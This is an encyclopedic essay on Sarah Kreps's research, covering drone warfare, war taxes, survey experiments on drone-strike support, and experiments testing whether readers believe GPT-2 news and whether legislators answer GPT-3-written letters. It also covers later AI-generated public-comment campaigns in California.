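# Sarah Kreps on AI-generated misinformation, public opinion and democracy

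## From the Air Force to the study of drones, 1999–2018

Sarah Kreps (born 1976) is an American political scientist at Cornell University who studies how new technologies affect war, public opinion and democratic government. Much of her recent work is on whether readers believe machine-written text when it looks like news, and whether legislators answer it when it looks like a letter from a constituent. She came to that subject after studying weapons. According to her eCornell biography, *Sarah Kreps*, she was an active-duty officer in the US Air Force from 1999 to 2003 and worked on surveillance technology. She received her doctorate in government from Georgetown University in 2007, joined Cornell in 2008, and now also directs its Tech Policy Institute.

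### War without visible costs

In 2014 Kreps and the philosopher John Kaag published *Drone Warfare*, a short book on the American use of remotely piloted aircraft to kill suspected terrorists. According to *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, a summary from CISAC, a Stanford research center, the United States made about 50 counterterrorism strikes with drones from 2001 to 2008 and about 450 from 2009 to 2014. Kaag and Kreps accepted that drones are precise and that they kill militants while sparing American troops and many civilians, and they did not call for a ban.

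Kaag and Kreps worried that drones weakened accountability for war, creating what they called "a loophole in Kant's democratic peace theory". Immanuel Kant held that citizens who must risk their lives and money in a war will be slow to agree to one, so a government that answers to them will be slow to start one. That restraint disappears when citizens no longer bear those risks. When no pilot can die, few soldiers are killed, and voters have little reason to notice fighting on another continent. Members of Congress also have little reason to step in, because anyone who votes against a counterterrorism measure will be blamed if an attack follows and will get no credit if none does. Courts usually defer to the executive on national security, and a judge could hardly review a strike beforehand when the chance to make it may last only a few minutes.

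They also argued that a weapon that hits exactly what its operator aims at can still kill the wrong person, because someone has to decide who counts as a target. According to Mena (2014) in *Book Review*, they objected to public enthusiasm that confuses accurate weapons with humane war.

The reviewer in Technology and Society's *Book Review* (2018) found the book timely but observed that many of its complaints apply to American counterterrorism as a whole. Deferential courts and a very broad authorization from Congress would also weaken oversight of a campaign with piloted jets. The reviewer also regretted that the scarcity of reliable data on strikes left much of the discussion speculative. Both points are fair. Kaag and Kreps gave a plausible account of incentives, but they would have to compare drones with other ways of using force to show that drones themselves cause the harm.

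Kreps next published *Drones: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2016), a general survey of the technology, its uses and its legal status. *Taxing Wars* (2018) then extended the argument about accountability to how wars are financed. Volunteer soldiers and drones had reduced most Americans' exposure to war casualties, and Kreps argued that borrowing had also reduced what they pay for war.

The book's evidence is historical. War taxes covered about a third of the American cost of the First World War, according to *One Reason We Have Endless War* (Kreps, 2018), an extract from the book. Harry Truman levied three during the Korean War, and opponents mocked him as "High Tax Harry". Lyndon Johnson learned from this and levied only one for Vietnam, in 1968. It was the last war tax, according to *Taxing American wars creates accountability, prevents lengthy conflict* (2018), a Cornell press release.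 After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government cut taxes and borrowed the whole cost of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Kreps gave two reasons for the change. Since 1945 the United States has fought only limited wars, which do not stir people to sacrifice as the world wars did. Peacetime taxes also stayed high after 1945 to pay for social programs, and voters came to feel that they already paid enough. Leaders therefore face what she called an "impossible trinity": they need more money for defense, they must keep the social programs, and they cannot raise taxes. They borrow instead, and the public stops asking whether the war is worth its price. Kreps suggested a small tax as a remedy, saying that even five cents on gasoline would make people think about where the money was going.

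Three reviewers discussed the book in Tankel's *Book Review Roundtable*, and two of their objections bear on the argument about accountability. Anthony Dworkin, of the European Council on Foreign Relations, noted that presidents often prolong wars because they fear being blamed for a bad outcome after ending them. He added that voters can punish leaders for a war even if they never paid a tax for it, as when anger over Iraq helped elect Barack Obama in 2008. Frederico Bartels, of the Heritage Foundation, argued that if the public wants military spending, social programs and no new taxes, politicians who borrow are doing what the public wants, so their borrowing is not a sign of democratic decline.

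In Kreps's own explanation, voters won't pay for small wars with unclear aims. But being small and having unclear aims may also make such wars drag on, however they are paid for. The history fits her account, but it can't be used to separate the effect of borrowing from the effect of the kind of war.

### What happens when every army has drones

Obama came to share the worry. In 2016 he imagined a future president able to carry on "perpetual wars all over the world", many of them covert. By then almost a dozen countries had armed drones, which raised the question of whether they would all behave as the United States had. Kreps and two other political scientists took up that question in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann 2016), an article in *International Security*.

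Their answer depended largely on the fact that the drones of the day, such as the American Predator and Reaper, flew low and slow, so any country with working air defenses could shoot them down. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) argued in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* that drones work well against militants in Yemen or the tribal regions of Pakistan, who have no serious air defenses, and that other governments would probably copy the American practice. In a war between states, drones would do little, since the enemy would shoot them down and no aircraft can hold ground anyway. They would also be of little use for coercion, which means threatening a rival to make it change its behavior, because a threat works only if the side making it can carry it out.

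The three authors thought drones might even help keep the peace in border disputes. Cheap surveillance makes a surprise attack harder to prepare, and a government that cannot count on surprise has less reason to attack.

They worried more about repression at home, which they thought scholars had neglected. Autocrats have often failed to crush protests because large numbers of soldiers would not fire on their fellow citizens. With drones, a few loyal operators in a central building could do the work of many willing soldiers. Research on who acquires armed drones supported the concern, since autocratic leaders were especially likely to seek them. (The authors also expected armed groups to use small drones as precision weapons, a subject Kreps returned to later.)

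Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, expected drones to have much larger effects between states. In the standard theory, a threat is believable when making it requires a sacrifice, such as sending troops to a border. Drones cost little and risk no pilots, so on that theory they signal weak resolve. According to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, Zegart argued that these same features make a threat believable in a long war, because what matters then is endurance, and a state that fights with drones can keep going almost indefinitely. She limited the claim to states with armed drones that face opponents without them. Her evidence came from a survey of 259 foreign military officers who attended American war colleges between 2015 and 2017, and their answers suggested that costly signals are less convincing than theorists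 assume. Experienced officers are a better sample for this purpose than students, but the survey still records only what they think would sway an enemy.

The disagreement was partly about which drones to consider. Zegart was thinking of the unmanned fighter jets then in development and faulted Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann for relying on Predators and Reapers. The three had limited their forecast to existing models and said that swarms, stealth or speed could change it.

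The forecast was out of date within a few years. In *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), two of whom had co-written the 2016 article, included Azerbaijan's war that autumn among their examples. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, direct drone strikes cause most of the casualties on both sides, according to the essay *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*. The deadliest drones there are small ones that a soldier steers through an onboard camera. The 2016 article had discussed small drones mainly as weapons for militants. Its reasoning about air defenses was sound for a Reaper but was little help in understanding small drones used by an army.

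Later evidence on crises short of war fits their calmer view better. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with a crew, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, described a survey experiment in *The Coming Drone Wars* (The National Interest, 2017) in which American experts and the American and Indian publics were more willing to send a drone into danger than a piloted aircraft, more willing to shoot one down, and less inclined to see the shooting as an escalation. Lin-Greenberg (2019) likewise concluded in *Remote Controlled Restraint* that drones bring more confrontations between states but little escalation. These findings support half of what Kaag and Kreps feared, since governments do take more risks when nobody is on board, but governments also find it easier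 to let the loss of a drone pass.

### Would Americans object? The drone-strike experiments

If voters tolerate drone strikes because nothing prompts them to think about the strikes, a prompt should change some minds, but polls showed little sign of this. In May 2015, Pew Research Center (2015) found that 58% of 2,002 American adults approved of the strikes. Kreps suspected that the wording of poll questions affected the results. Pollsters usually asked whether people favored using drones against suspected terrorists, adopting the government's description of the targets and leaving out bystanders.

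She tested this with a survey experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to read different texts and compares their answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so any difference larger than chance would produce is probably due to the text. In the first version, which Kreps described for Good Authority in 2014, about 52% of the comparison group supported strikes. Support was between 27% and 29% among respondents whose question raised doubts about who the targets were or mentioned harm to civilians.

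Charles Dunlap, a law professor, objected that the survey's respondents came from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service where people do small online tasks for pay, and that one text said strikes had "often" killed civilians. Kreps and her co-author Geoffrey Wallace replied in Just Security's *Public Opinion, International Law, and Drone Strikes* that even the lowest of the main estimates put civilians at about 7% of those killed between 2002 and 2014. They had also reweighted the answers to match a different balance of Democrats and Republicans and found similar effects.

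Kreps and Wallace got a better answer from a second experiment, on a nationally representative sample, published in 2016 as *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes*. They ran it in September 2013 with about 2,000 American adults (2,394, according to Peace Science Digest's *International Influence on U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes*). Before answering, each respondent read a short argument, except in the comparison group, which read none. The argument came from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's senior military officers), the United Nations, or the campaign group Human Rights Watch. It addressed whether strikes work, whether they violate other countries' sovereignty, or whether they do enough to protect civilians. The Joint Chiefs always defended the strikes, and the other two always criticized them.

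The authors reported the results in OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes*:

| Speaker | Argument | Change in support for strikes |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations or Human Rights Watch | Strikes violate sovereignty, or do too little to prevent civilian deaths | Down 6 to 8 points |
| United Nations or Human Rights Watch | Strikes do not work militarily | Down about half as much |
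| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Strikes work and respect international law | Little change |

A seven-point drop from Pew's 58% would leave 51%, close to an even split. The drop is also far smaller than the 23 to 25 points in the first experiment. The two experiments used different samples and different texts. The question in the first presented civilian harm as a fact, while in the second a named critic alleged it, and readers can discount a critic's claim. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to what a campaign by Human Rights Watch could achieve, but even it may overstate the effect, because respondents heard only one side and answered at once.

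The two studies also differ on legal objections. Doubts about whether strikes had legal authorization made no clear difference in the first, but criticism about sovereignty did in the second. Concern for civilians made a difference in both.

Neither experiment tests Kaag and Kreps's central claim in *Drone Warfare*, that the public stays quiet because drones do not put its own side at risk. A critic in OpenGlobalRights' *When it comes to drones, do Americans really care about international law?* pointed out that Kreps and Wallace varied the casualties that strikes inflict but never those that American forces might suffer. The experiments do show that support for drones was softer than the polls implied. Hanchett (2022), in *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare*, reports a later survey by Kreps and two doctoral students in which strikes with United Nations approval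 won more support.

### Terms for the experiments on AI

When Kreps turned to AI, she continued to use survey experiments and added field experiments, which are randomized tests on people going about their normal work. In both, a difference is statistically significant by convention if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than one time in twenty, but it can still be too small to matter.

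A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. The method for calculating a 95% interval would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For Pew's 58%, the interval would be roughly 56% to 60% if the 2,002 respondents were a simple random sample. Smaller groups have wider intervals. If Kreps and Wallace divided their respondents evenly among nine arguments and a comparison group, each group had about 240 people and an interval of about 6 points either way, so a gap of 3 or 4 points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

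Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive, including disinformation, which is meant to deceive. A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 or GPT-3, is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or produce text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count roughly measures its size.

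## Do readers believe AI-written news? The GPT-2 experiments, 2019–2020

In February 2019 OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. The largest had 1.5 billion. The company had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given the opening of a news story, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page or more, though its text sometimes became repetitive or went off topic. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it withheld the larger versions because people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment.

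Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the academic reaction as largely negative, with some critics suspecting that OpenAI wanted media attention. In May OpenAI moved to a staged release, publishing the model in steps, smallest version first, so that researchers could study misuse before the next step. The version with 355 million parameters (355M) came out that month, the 774M version in August and the full 1.5B in November.

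Between releases, OpenAI gave four outside institutions access to the larger models. Kreps and Miles McCain, founder of the group Politiwatch, worked on the partnership with Cornell, studying whether people would believe what GPT-2 wrote.

### Hand-picked stories about a North Korean ship

Kreps and McCain ran their first test in July 2019 with the 355M model, which anyone could download. They gave it the first two paragraphs of a real *New York Times* report on the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, generated 20 continuations and picked the three most convincing. About 500 people recruited through Mechanical Turk then read the two real paragraphs, followed by either one of the three continuations or the rest of the *Times* article.

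Kreps and McCain reported the results in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Not Your Father's Bots*. The *Times* article seemed credible to 83% of its readers. The most credible machine-written text seemed credible to 72%, and the least credible to 58%. About a quarter of those who read the *Times* article said they would share it on social media, and the figure for the least credible text was statistically indistinguishable.

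With about 125 readers per group, the 11-point gap between the *Times* and GPT-2's best text has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 21 points. Readers may have found that text almost as credible as the newspaper's, or much less credible.

The texts that respondents rated contained strange errors. The online appendix to *All the News that’s Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the later journal article, reproduces all three. In one, an ambassador refers to North Korea's "legitimate game-show celebrations". Another describes Ted Lieu, a California congressman, as the chairman of a committee that does not exist, and the third explains "DPRK" as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. The authors list the last two errors as examples of those they screened out, but both appear in the texts that respondents read. A majority of each group still found its text credible.

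Perhaps readers trusted the first two paragraphs, which a professional journalist had written about a real event, and skimmed the rest. Kreps and McCain chose this design because they imagined a disinformation campaign in which people write the false opening and a model supplies the filler. But the opening in their test was true, so the ratings may be higher than an invented event would get. A group that read only the two real paragraphs would have shown how much GPT-2's text raised or lowered the story's credibility.

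Kreps and McCain repeated the test with the 1.5B model in August and the 774M model in September, again choosing the best outputs. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, readers found the 355M texts credible about 66% of the time and the larger models' texts about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for the real *Times* article. One 774M text scored higher than that article. Kreps and McCain surveyed different people on different dates for each model instead of randomly assigning readers to models, so some of the difference between sizes could come from who took each survey.

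*All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, reports all three experiments. Its disclosures matter because the research was relevant to a decision OpenAI was making. OpenAI had provided free early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement, and Miles Brundage worked for the company. Kreps paid for the study from her own research funds. The researchers posted their data and code, so outsiders can check the analysis.

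### Party, slant and a warning label

Most Americans don't have strong feelings about a ship seizure, so for the second experiment, in September 2019, the authors chose immigration and recruited 1,506 people. They took three news stories about caravans of Central American migrants, one each from the left-leaning *Huffington Post*, the centrist Associated Press and the right-leaning Fox News. The 1.5B model wrote 20 continuations of each story's first sentence. Two people ranked them for grammar, style, accuracy and coherence, and the authors used the top-ranked one for each story.

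The experiment had a 3 × 3 design. Each respondent read a story with one of the three slants, in one of three forms: the original, GPT-2's version, or GPT-2's version below a warning. Respondents then rated the story's credibility and answered questions about immigration.

Readers were more likely to believe stories that suited their politics. Democrats found the original *Huffington Post* story the most credible and Republicans the Fox story, although the texts did not name the outlets. Kreps and colleagues explained in a summary for the American Political Science Association that the warning had the most effect when readers would otherwise have found the story at least somewhat credible. It lowered the credibility of the *Huffington Post* version among both Republicans and Democrats but did not change Democrats' view of the Fox version, which they already distrusted.

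College graduates and people who read news online every day gave lower credibility ratings in general, and the daily readers were also better at telling GPT-2's version from the original.

The warning was much stronger than a label reading "written by AI". Readers saw a statement that the article "might contain false or misleading information" and an appeal not to be fooled. AI-generated content was mentioned only at the end of a list that included doctored images and false attributions. The experiment therefore can't show how readers would respond to a plain AI label. The warning also never appeared on a human-written story. It might have lowered readers' ratings of a genuine Associated Press report just as much, in which case it would have made them more suspicious without helping them tell real stories from fake ones.

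None of the stories changed what people thought about immigration levels. According to the appendix, the same was true of the border wall, which Republicans supported and Democrats opposed regardless of what they had read. Nor did reading a story strengthen people's existing views, whether they agreed or disagreed with it.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers asked about immigration only after the story, so they could compare groups but could not measure whether any individual's views had changed. Every group read something about migrants, so they could not compare readers with people who had read nothing. Republicans made up 28% of the sample, or about 47 people in each of the nine groups, so a simple percentage for Republicans in one group has a margin of error of around 14 points. The study could easily have missed a 5-point effect within one party.

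GPT-2's text was not written to persuade, either. Kreps and McCain had noted in 2019 that users could not easily make the model argue for a position. Its continuation of the Associated Press story drifts off to Petro Poroshenko, who had recently been president of Ukraine.

### Stories without a human editor

A campaign that wanted thousands of articles might not bother to choose the best 3 texts out of 20, so in October 2019 the authors tested GPT-2 without hand-picking. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of three models, all from the first sentence of the same *Times* article, and the authors used 200 from each. A short program removed advertisements, newsletter notices and unfinished final sentences. For each model, about 200 people each read a different story and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. The authors added the three ratings and converted the total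 to a score between 1 and 10.

They reported the averages twice. Between the two reports the 1.5B model's score rose very slightly and the 355M model's rose a good deal:

| Model | Mean score, 2019 report | Mean score, 2020 article | Approximate 95% interval for the 2020 mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | 6.65 | 6.4 to 6.9 |
| 774M | 6.72 | 6.72 | 6.5 to 7.0 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 6.93 | 6.7 to 7.2 |

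The intervals here are estimates from the reliability statistics in the appendix. The variance of the sum of the three answers equals nine times their average covariance, divided by Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how consistent the answers are). This variance is about 4, so individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the average of 200 scores has a margin of error of a little under 0.3.

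Neither the article nor its appendix explains the change from 6.07 to 6.65. The 2019 write-up called the 355M model significantly less effective than the other two, but with the later figure, none of the three clearly differs from another.

Another statistic in the appendix makes the discrepancy harder to explain. The authors compared the full distributions of scores for the 355M and 774M models. At the point on the scale where the two differed most, the share of readers who had given that score or a lower one was 61 percentage points higher for the 355M model. There was almost no gap in the opposite direction, so on a ten-point scale the averages would have to differ by at least 0.17, but the published averages differ by 0.07. The older figures don't fit well either, since a difference of 0.65 with this much spread would normally produce a gap of about 13 points. A mistake in scaling the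 355M scores could explain all this, but that is a guess.

### How OpenAI used the results

When OpenAI released the 774M model in August 2019, it cited the Cornell research's figures of 72% and 83% and wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. In November, it cited the Cornell scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. But this time OpenAI said the gain from 774M to 1.5B seemed low, which made it "more inclined" to release the largest model. It then released the model.

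This makes some sense because the 774M model was already public, so what mattered was how much harm the larger one would add. The estimate of that gain also barely changed between the two versions, from 0.19 to 0.21. But the estimate was imprecise, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.6. The data are therefore consistent with no improvement or with one nearly as large as the 2019 gap between the 355M and 774M models. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become statistically significant with more respondents.

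Solaiman and colleagues also described the Cornell work as evidence of diminishing returns from larger models. That pattern depends on the 355M model's score, which changed the most between the 2019 and 2020 scores. The first increase in model size added 0.65 and the next added 0.19 in the 2019 scores, compared with 0.07 and 0.21 in the 2020 scores.

An average score helps predict the effect of an automated campaign, but it may be the wrong measure for a propagandist who selects texts by hand and cares only about the best ones. Of about 200 readers per model, 38 gave the 1.5B model a score of 9 or 10, compared with 28 for the 774M model. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it suggests the larger model may be more useful to such a propagandist.

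The Cornell scores were only one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full model. It had also found no strong evidence of misuse, and other groups had already built similar models. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated GPT-2, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that secrecy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that the delay did little good because the model was so easy to replicate, but thought the delay might set a useful precedent.

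Misuse later became visible. By November 2025, foreign governments, chiefly those of China and Russia, were using generative models for personalized disinformation campaigns, according to a *Foreign Affairs* article summarized in Detector Media's *Artificial intelligence is intensifying the disinformation war*.

### Finding a story credible and knowing who wrote it

Kreps and her co-authors concluded that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing between AI- and human-generated text". Their experiments did not test this, because participants rated the credibility of texts and did not have to say whether a person or a machine had written them. A reader may distrust a human journalist, or believe a story while suspecting that software wrote it. Kreps and her co-authors wrote in the working paper's abstract that the ship-seizure experiment measured "human detection". In the published abstract,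 they changed this to "human perceptions", which is accurate, but kept the conclusion.

In comments on the uncurated stories, several readers suspected "fake news", but none suggested that the author was not human. Others noticed missing sources or factual mistakes and still found the story plausible. But one reader of a story from the 355M model objected that it described two "long and bitter nuclear wars" between the United States and North Korea.

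Studies that did test whether readers could recognize machine-written text partly support the conclusion. Solaiman and colleagues cite 2019 work by Ippolito and colleagues in which untrained Mechanical Turk workers did about as well as chance at telling human from machine text, while university students who had first gone through examples together did much better.

The credibility scores may also not apply to news as a whole, because the ship-seizure experiment and the one with uncurated stories used the same *Times* article. Few readers would know who represents North Korea at the United Nations, so most had little chance of catching a false name. GPT-2's stories might have scored lower if they had covered a local election or a football match.

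### Larger models and persuasion since 2020

Kreps and McCain predicted in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that GPT-3, GPT-2's far larger successor, would make the problem worse. Detection did become harder. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) asked people whether short news articles came from a person or a model. Accuracy fell from 76% for the smallest GPT-3 model, with 125 million parameters, to 52% for the largest, with 175 billion. Guessing would give 50%. Kreps and her colleagues had tested models with 355 million to 1.5 billion parameters, a range too narrow to show much of this decline.

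Model size has mattered less for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion*, compared messages from 24 models. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than much smaller ones, and most of their advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic. GPT-2 often did neither, so it had more to gain from added size than later models did.

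The finding that AI text does not change minds has held up less well, even when people read only one article. A Stanford team gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from real Russian and Iranian propaganda and had it write short articles making the same point, according to Washington Monthly's *AI Can Make You Believe Russian Propaganda* (2023). One claim was that Saudi Arabia would pay for Donald Trump's border wall. Goldstein and colleagues (2024) reported in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* that about 24% of people who read no article agreed with the claims, compared with 44% of those who read GPT-3's version and 47% of those who read the original propaganda.

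The two results are compatible. Each Stanford article argued for a specific claim, often one that readers had probably never considered, and the researchers then asked readers whether they agreed with it. Kreps and her colleagues had people read a rambling news story that made no particular case, then asked for their views on immigration, a subject on which most Americans had already made up their minds. Their result is reasonable evidence that one such story does little to change firm opinions. They wrote that sounding credible is not the same as persuading, "at least not on the topics we studied".

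Talking with a chatbot differs from reading a news story because the chatbot can answer a person's objections. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk with a model that argued for a candidate before the 2024 presidential election. The model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points.

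Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with static messages in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation was roughly 40% to 50% more persuasive than a static message of about 200 words from the same model, but the static messages also changed opinions. Training models or instructing them to be more persuasive worked, but it tended to make their claims less accurate. The participants in these studies had agreed to spend several minutes discussing politics with a chatbot, which is more attention than most people give to an article in a news feed. A propagandist may find it harder to get voters to start such a conversation than to persuade them once it has begun.

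## AI-written letters to legislators and the argument about democracy, from 2020

In 2020 Kreps shifted her research from news readers to legislators. Legislators have long used letters to judge what voters care about, partly because a letter takes effort to write. Astroturfing exploits this by faking grassroots support with many messages that seem to come from separate citizens. It was fairly easy to spot when the messages were copies of one another, but a language model can word each one differently. Kreps and Douglas Kriner, another political scientist at Cornell, ran a field experiment to test whether legislators would answer AI-written letters.

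### Six issues and 32,398 emails

Members of a student political group at Cornell wrote letters on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education from either a left-wing or a right-wing position. According to Blackwood's *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (2023), Kreps and Kriner gave GPT-3 twelve letters as examples, one per side per issue, and had it generate 100 for each side of each issue, or 1,200 in all.

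The researchers invented the senders' names by combining common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). They also phoned about 30 legislative offices to ask how much email arrived each week, so they could avoid looking like spammers. A program then sent 32,398 emails, half written by students and half by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators, who each received four or five.

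Legislators answered 17.3% of the students' letters and 15.4% of GPT-3's, a gap of 1.9 percentage points and a relative drop of 11%. If each email is treated as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1.1 to 2.7 points.

The gap varied by issue. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Kreps and Kriner reported nearly identical reply rates on gun control and health. On education, GPT-3's letters had a slightly higher reply rate, though not significantly. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was lower, by about 4 points according to this article but by only 2 according to an essay the two published later in 2023. The larger figure must be about right, because if each issue had a similar number of letters and three issues showed no gap, the other three need an average gap of about 3.8 points to produce the overall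 gap of 1.9. The essay probably gave the overall gap as the gap for those three issues.

That gap means GPT-3's letters got roughly a fifth fewer replies than students' letters would have on those three subjects, which is harder to dismiss than the headline figure. It is unclear why these subjects differed. GPT-3 had only two example letters per issue, so one weak example could have affected every letter it wrote on that issue.

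### What legislators noticed

Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy legislator would ignore an obviously robotic message, so similar reply rates meant that GPT-3's letters had passed as real. Earlier researchers had written to legislators under Black, Hispanic or Muslim names and used differences in reply rates to detect discrimination. Kreps and Kriner rely mostly on the absence of a difference, but offices may treat two letters alike for reasons unrelated to whether they believe them. For example, an office that sends everyone an automatic reply would show no difference.

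One legislator received a letter in favor of gun rights, written by GPT-3, from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father. The legislator wrote back to ask whether Rebecca was really the writer's name and to request a meeting.

The student letters were also fake, since no constituent had sent them. The experiment therefore compares two ways of writing fake letters. Its firmest result is that software could already write them nearly as well as politically active undergraduates in 2020. A third group of identical form letters would have shown how much the varied wording helped.

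A reply also does not mean that a letter changed anyone's mind. In The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, a former congressman from New York recalled that his briefing before a vote usually included a count of constituents' emails and calls. A fake letter could be included in that count even if it got no reply.

Kreps and Kriner afterwards told the legislators about the study, and several explained how they had caught fakes. Some ignored any letter whose writer did not claim to live in the district. Others represented so few people that they could spot a fake by an unfamiliar name. One from a poorer district said that constituents "write like they talk", while the suspicious letters were formal. But style can be an unreliable guide. The New Republic reprinted the openings of two letters about guns and mixed up which one a student had written and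 which one GPT-3 had written.

Daniel Linville, a member of West Virginia's House of Delegates, objected that the researchers had made up work for legislators who often have other jobs and few staff. He also said the researchers had not answered his questions. The Intermountain column that reports his complaint, *Probably needs to be a law* (2023), wrongly describes all the letters as AI-generated, but his objection doesn't depend on that. At two minutes per email, the study would have taken about 1,080 hours of other people's time, or nine minutes per legislator.

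Cornell gave the design an extra ethics review. *Can We Reduce Deception in Elite Field Experiments* (2020) reports that deception is common in this kind of research and tests a less deceptive method on state legislative offices. Kreps and Kriner could hardly have announced their test in advance, but they might have recruited real constituents, each willing to send either their own letter or one that GPT-3 had drafted for them. That study would have been slower and smaller, but the replies would have gone to real constituents.

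### Fake mail and public comments

Kreps and Kriner argued in *How AI Threatens Democracy* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2023) that generative AI endangers representation, accountability and trust.

The argument about representation has the most data supporting it. Officials can respond to voters only if they know what voters want. Polls help, but most citizens know little about most policies, so legislators pay special attention to people who care enough to write. Fake letters could therefore mislead legislators about which issues matter to voters and which side has more support. The 2020 experiment supports the claim that legislators answer such letters, but the idea that the letters would change their view of their districts was conjecture.

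Kreps and Kriner extended the argument to regulators, who must usually invite public comments before adopting a rule. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. An organized campaign for repeal produced more than 8 million, and a college student who opposed it used a script to produce 7 million. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38%. This repetition made the manipulation easy to see, but a language model would remove that clue. The essay describes the campaign for repeal as unsuccessful because it was detected, but the commission repealed the rules that December.

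A case close to the predicted one occurred in Southern California in 2025. The region's air-quality agency proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and received more than 20,000 emails opposing them. A typical agenda item draws fewer than half a dozen. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint from the *Los Angeles Times*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells "AI-powered" advocacy software and offers custom letters in place of form letters. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. According to Canary Media, he is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility.

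The agency's staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Five answered, and three of them knew nothing about the emails. Five answers are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were fake, because the 95% interval for the share runs from about 15% to 95%. It is also unclear how CiviClick used AI, and the company said it had contacted over half a million people to find supporters.

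The board rejected the proposal 7 to 5. With a margin that thin, the emails could have mattered, and agency insiders thought they did. But about 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

In a later, smaller case near San Francisco, a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters to the regional air district about a rule phasing out gas water heaters, Green (2026) reported in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Chevron gave the group about $150,000 in the same quarter, though nobody has shown what the money was for. The district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year.

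These cases support the essay's forecast about public comments better than its forecast about legislators' mail. They also differ from the threat Kreps and Kriner had in mind. Kreps had worried about foreign governments, but the California campaigns were domestic lobbying by identifiable firms. The emails in Southern California apparently carried the names of real residents, a practice avoided in the 2020 experiment. John Kaehny, of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, had told Gothamist in 2023 that a malicious sender might take names from a voter database to do this.

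Fake letters to legislators don't require AI. In Idaho, several lawmakers received emails about a grocery tax under the names of people they recognized, but the addresses were wrong, and the people they asked had not sent them. Logan Finney of Idaho Reports described the emails as fake but did not show that a model wrote them. We also can't assume that AI wrote the seemingly fake comments against renewable energy in SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

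### Elections since 2024

Kreps and Kriner's argument about accountability was more speculative. Voters can punish officials only if they know what the officials did. In 2016, Russian operatives posing as Americans made small grammatical mistakes, which ChatGPT would have corrected. Researchers had also found AI-written propaganda about as believable as propaganda written by people. Kreps and Kriner inferred that a steady stream of targeted falsehoods could leave voters judging officials on invented records. There was evidence that AI-written propaganda was believable but none that it would affect elections in this way, and they conceded elsewhere in the essay that misinformation often fails to change minds.

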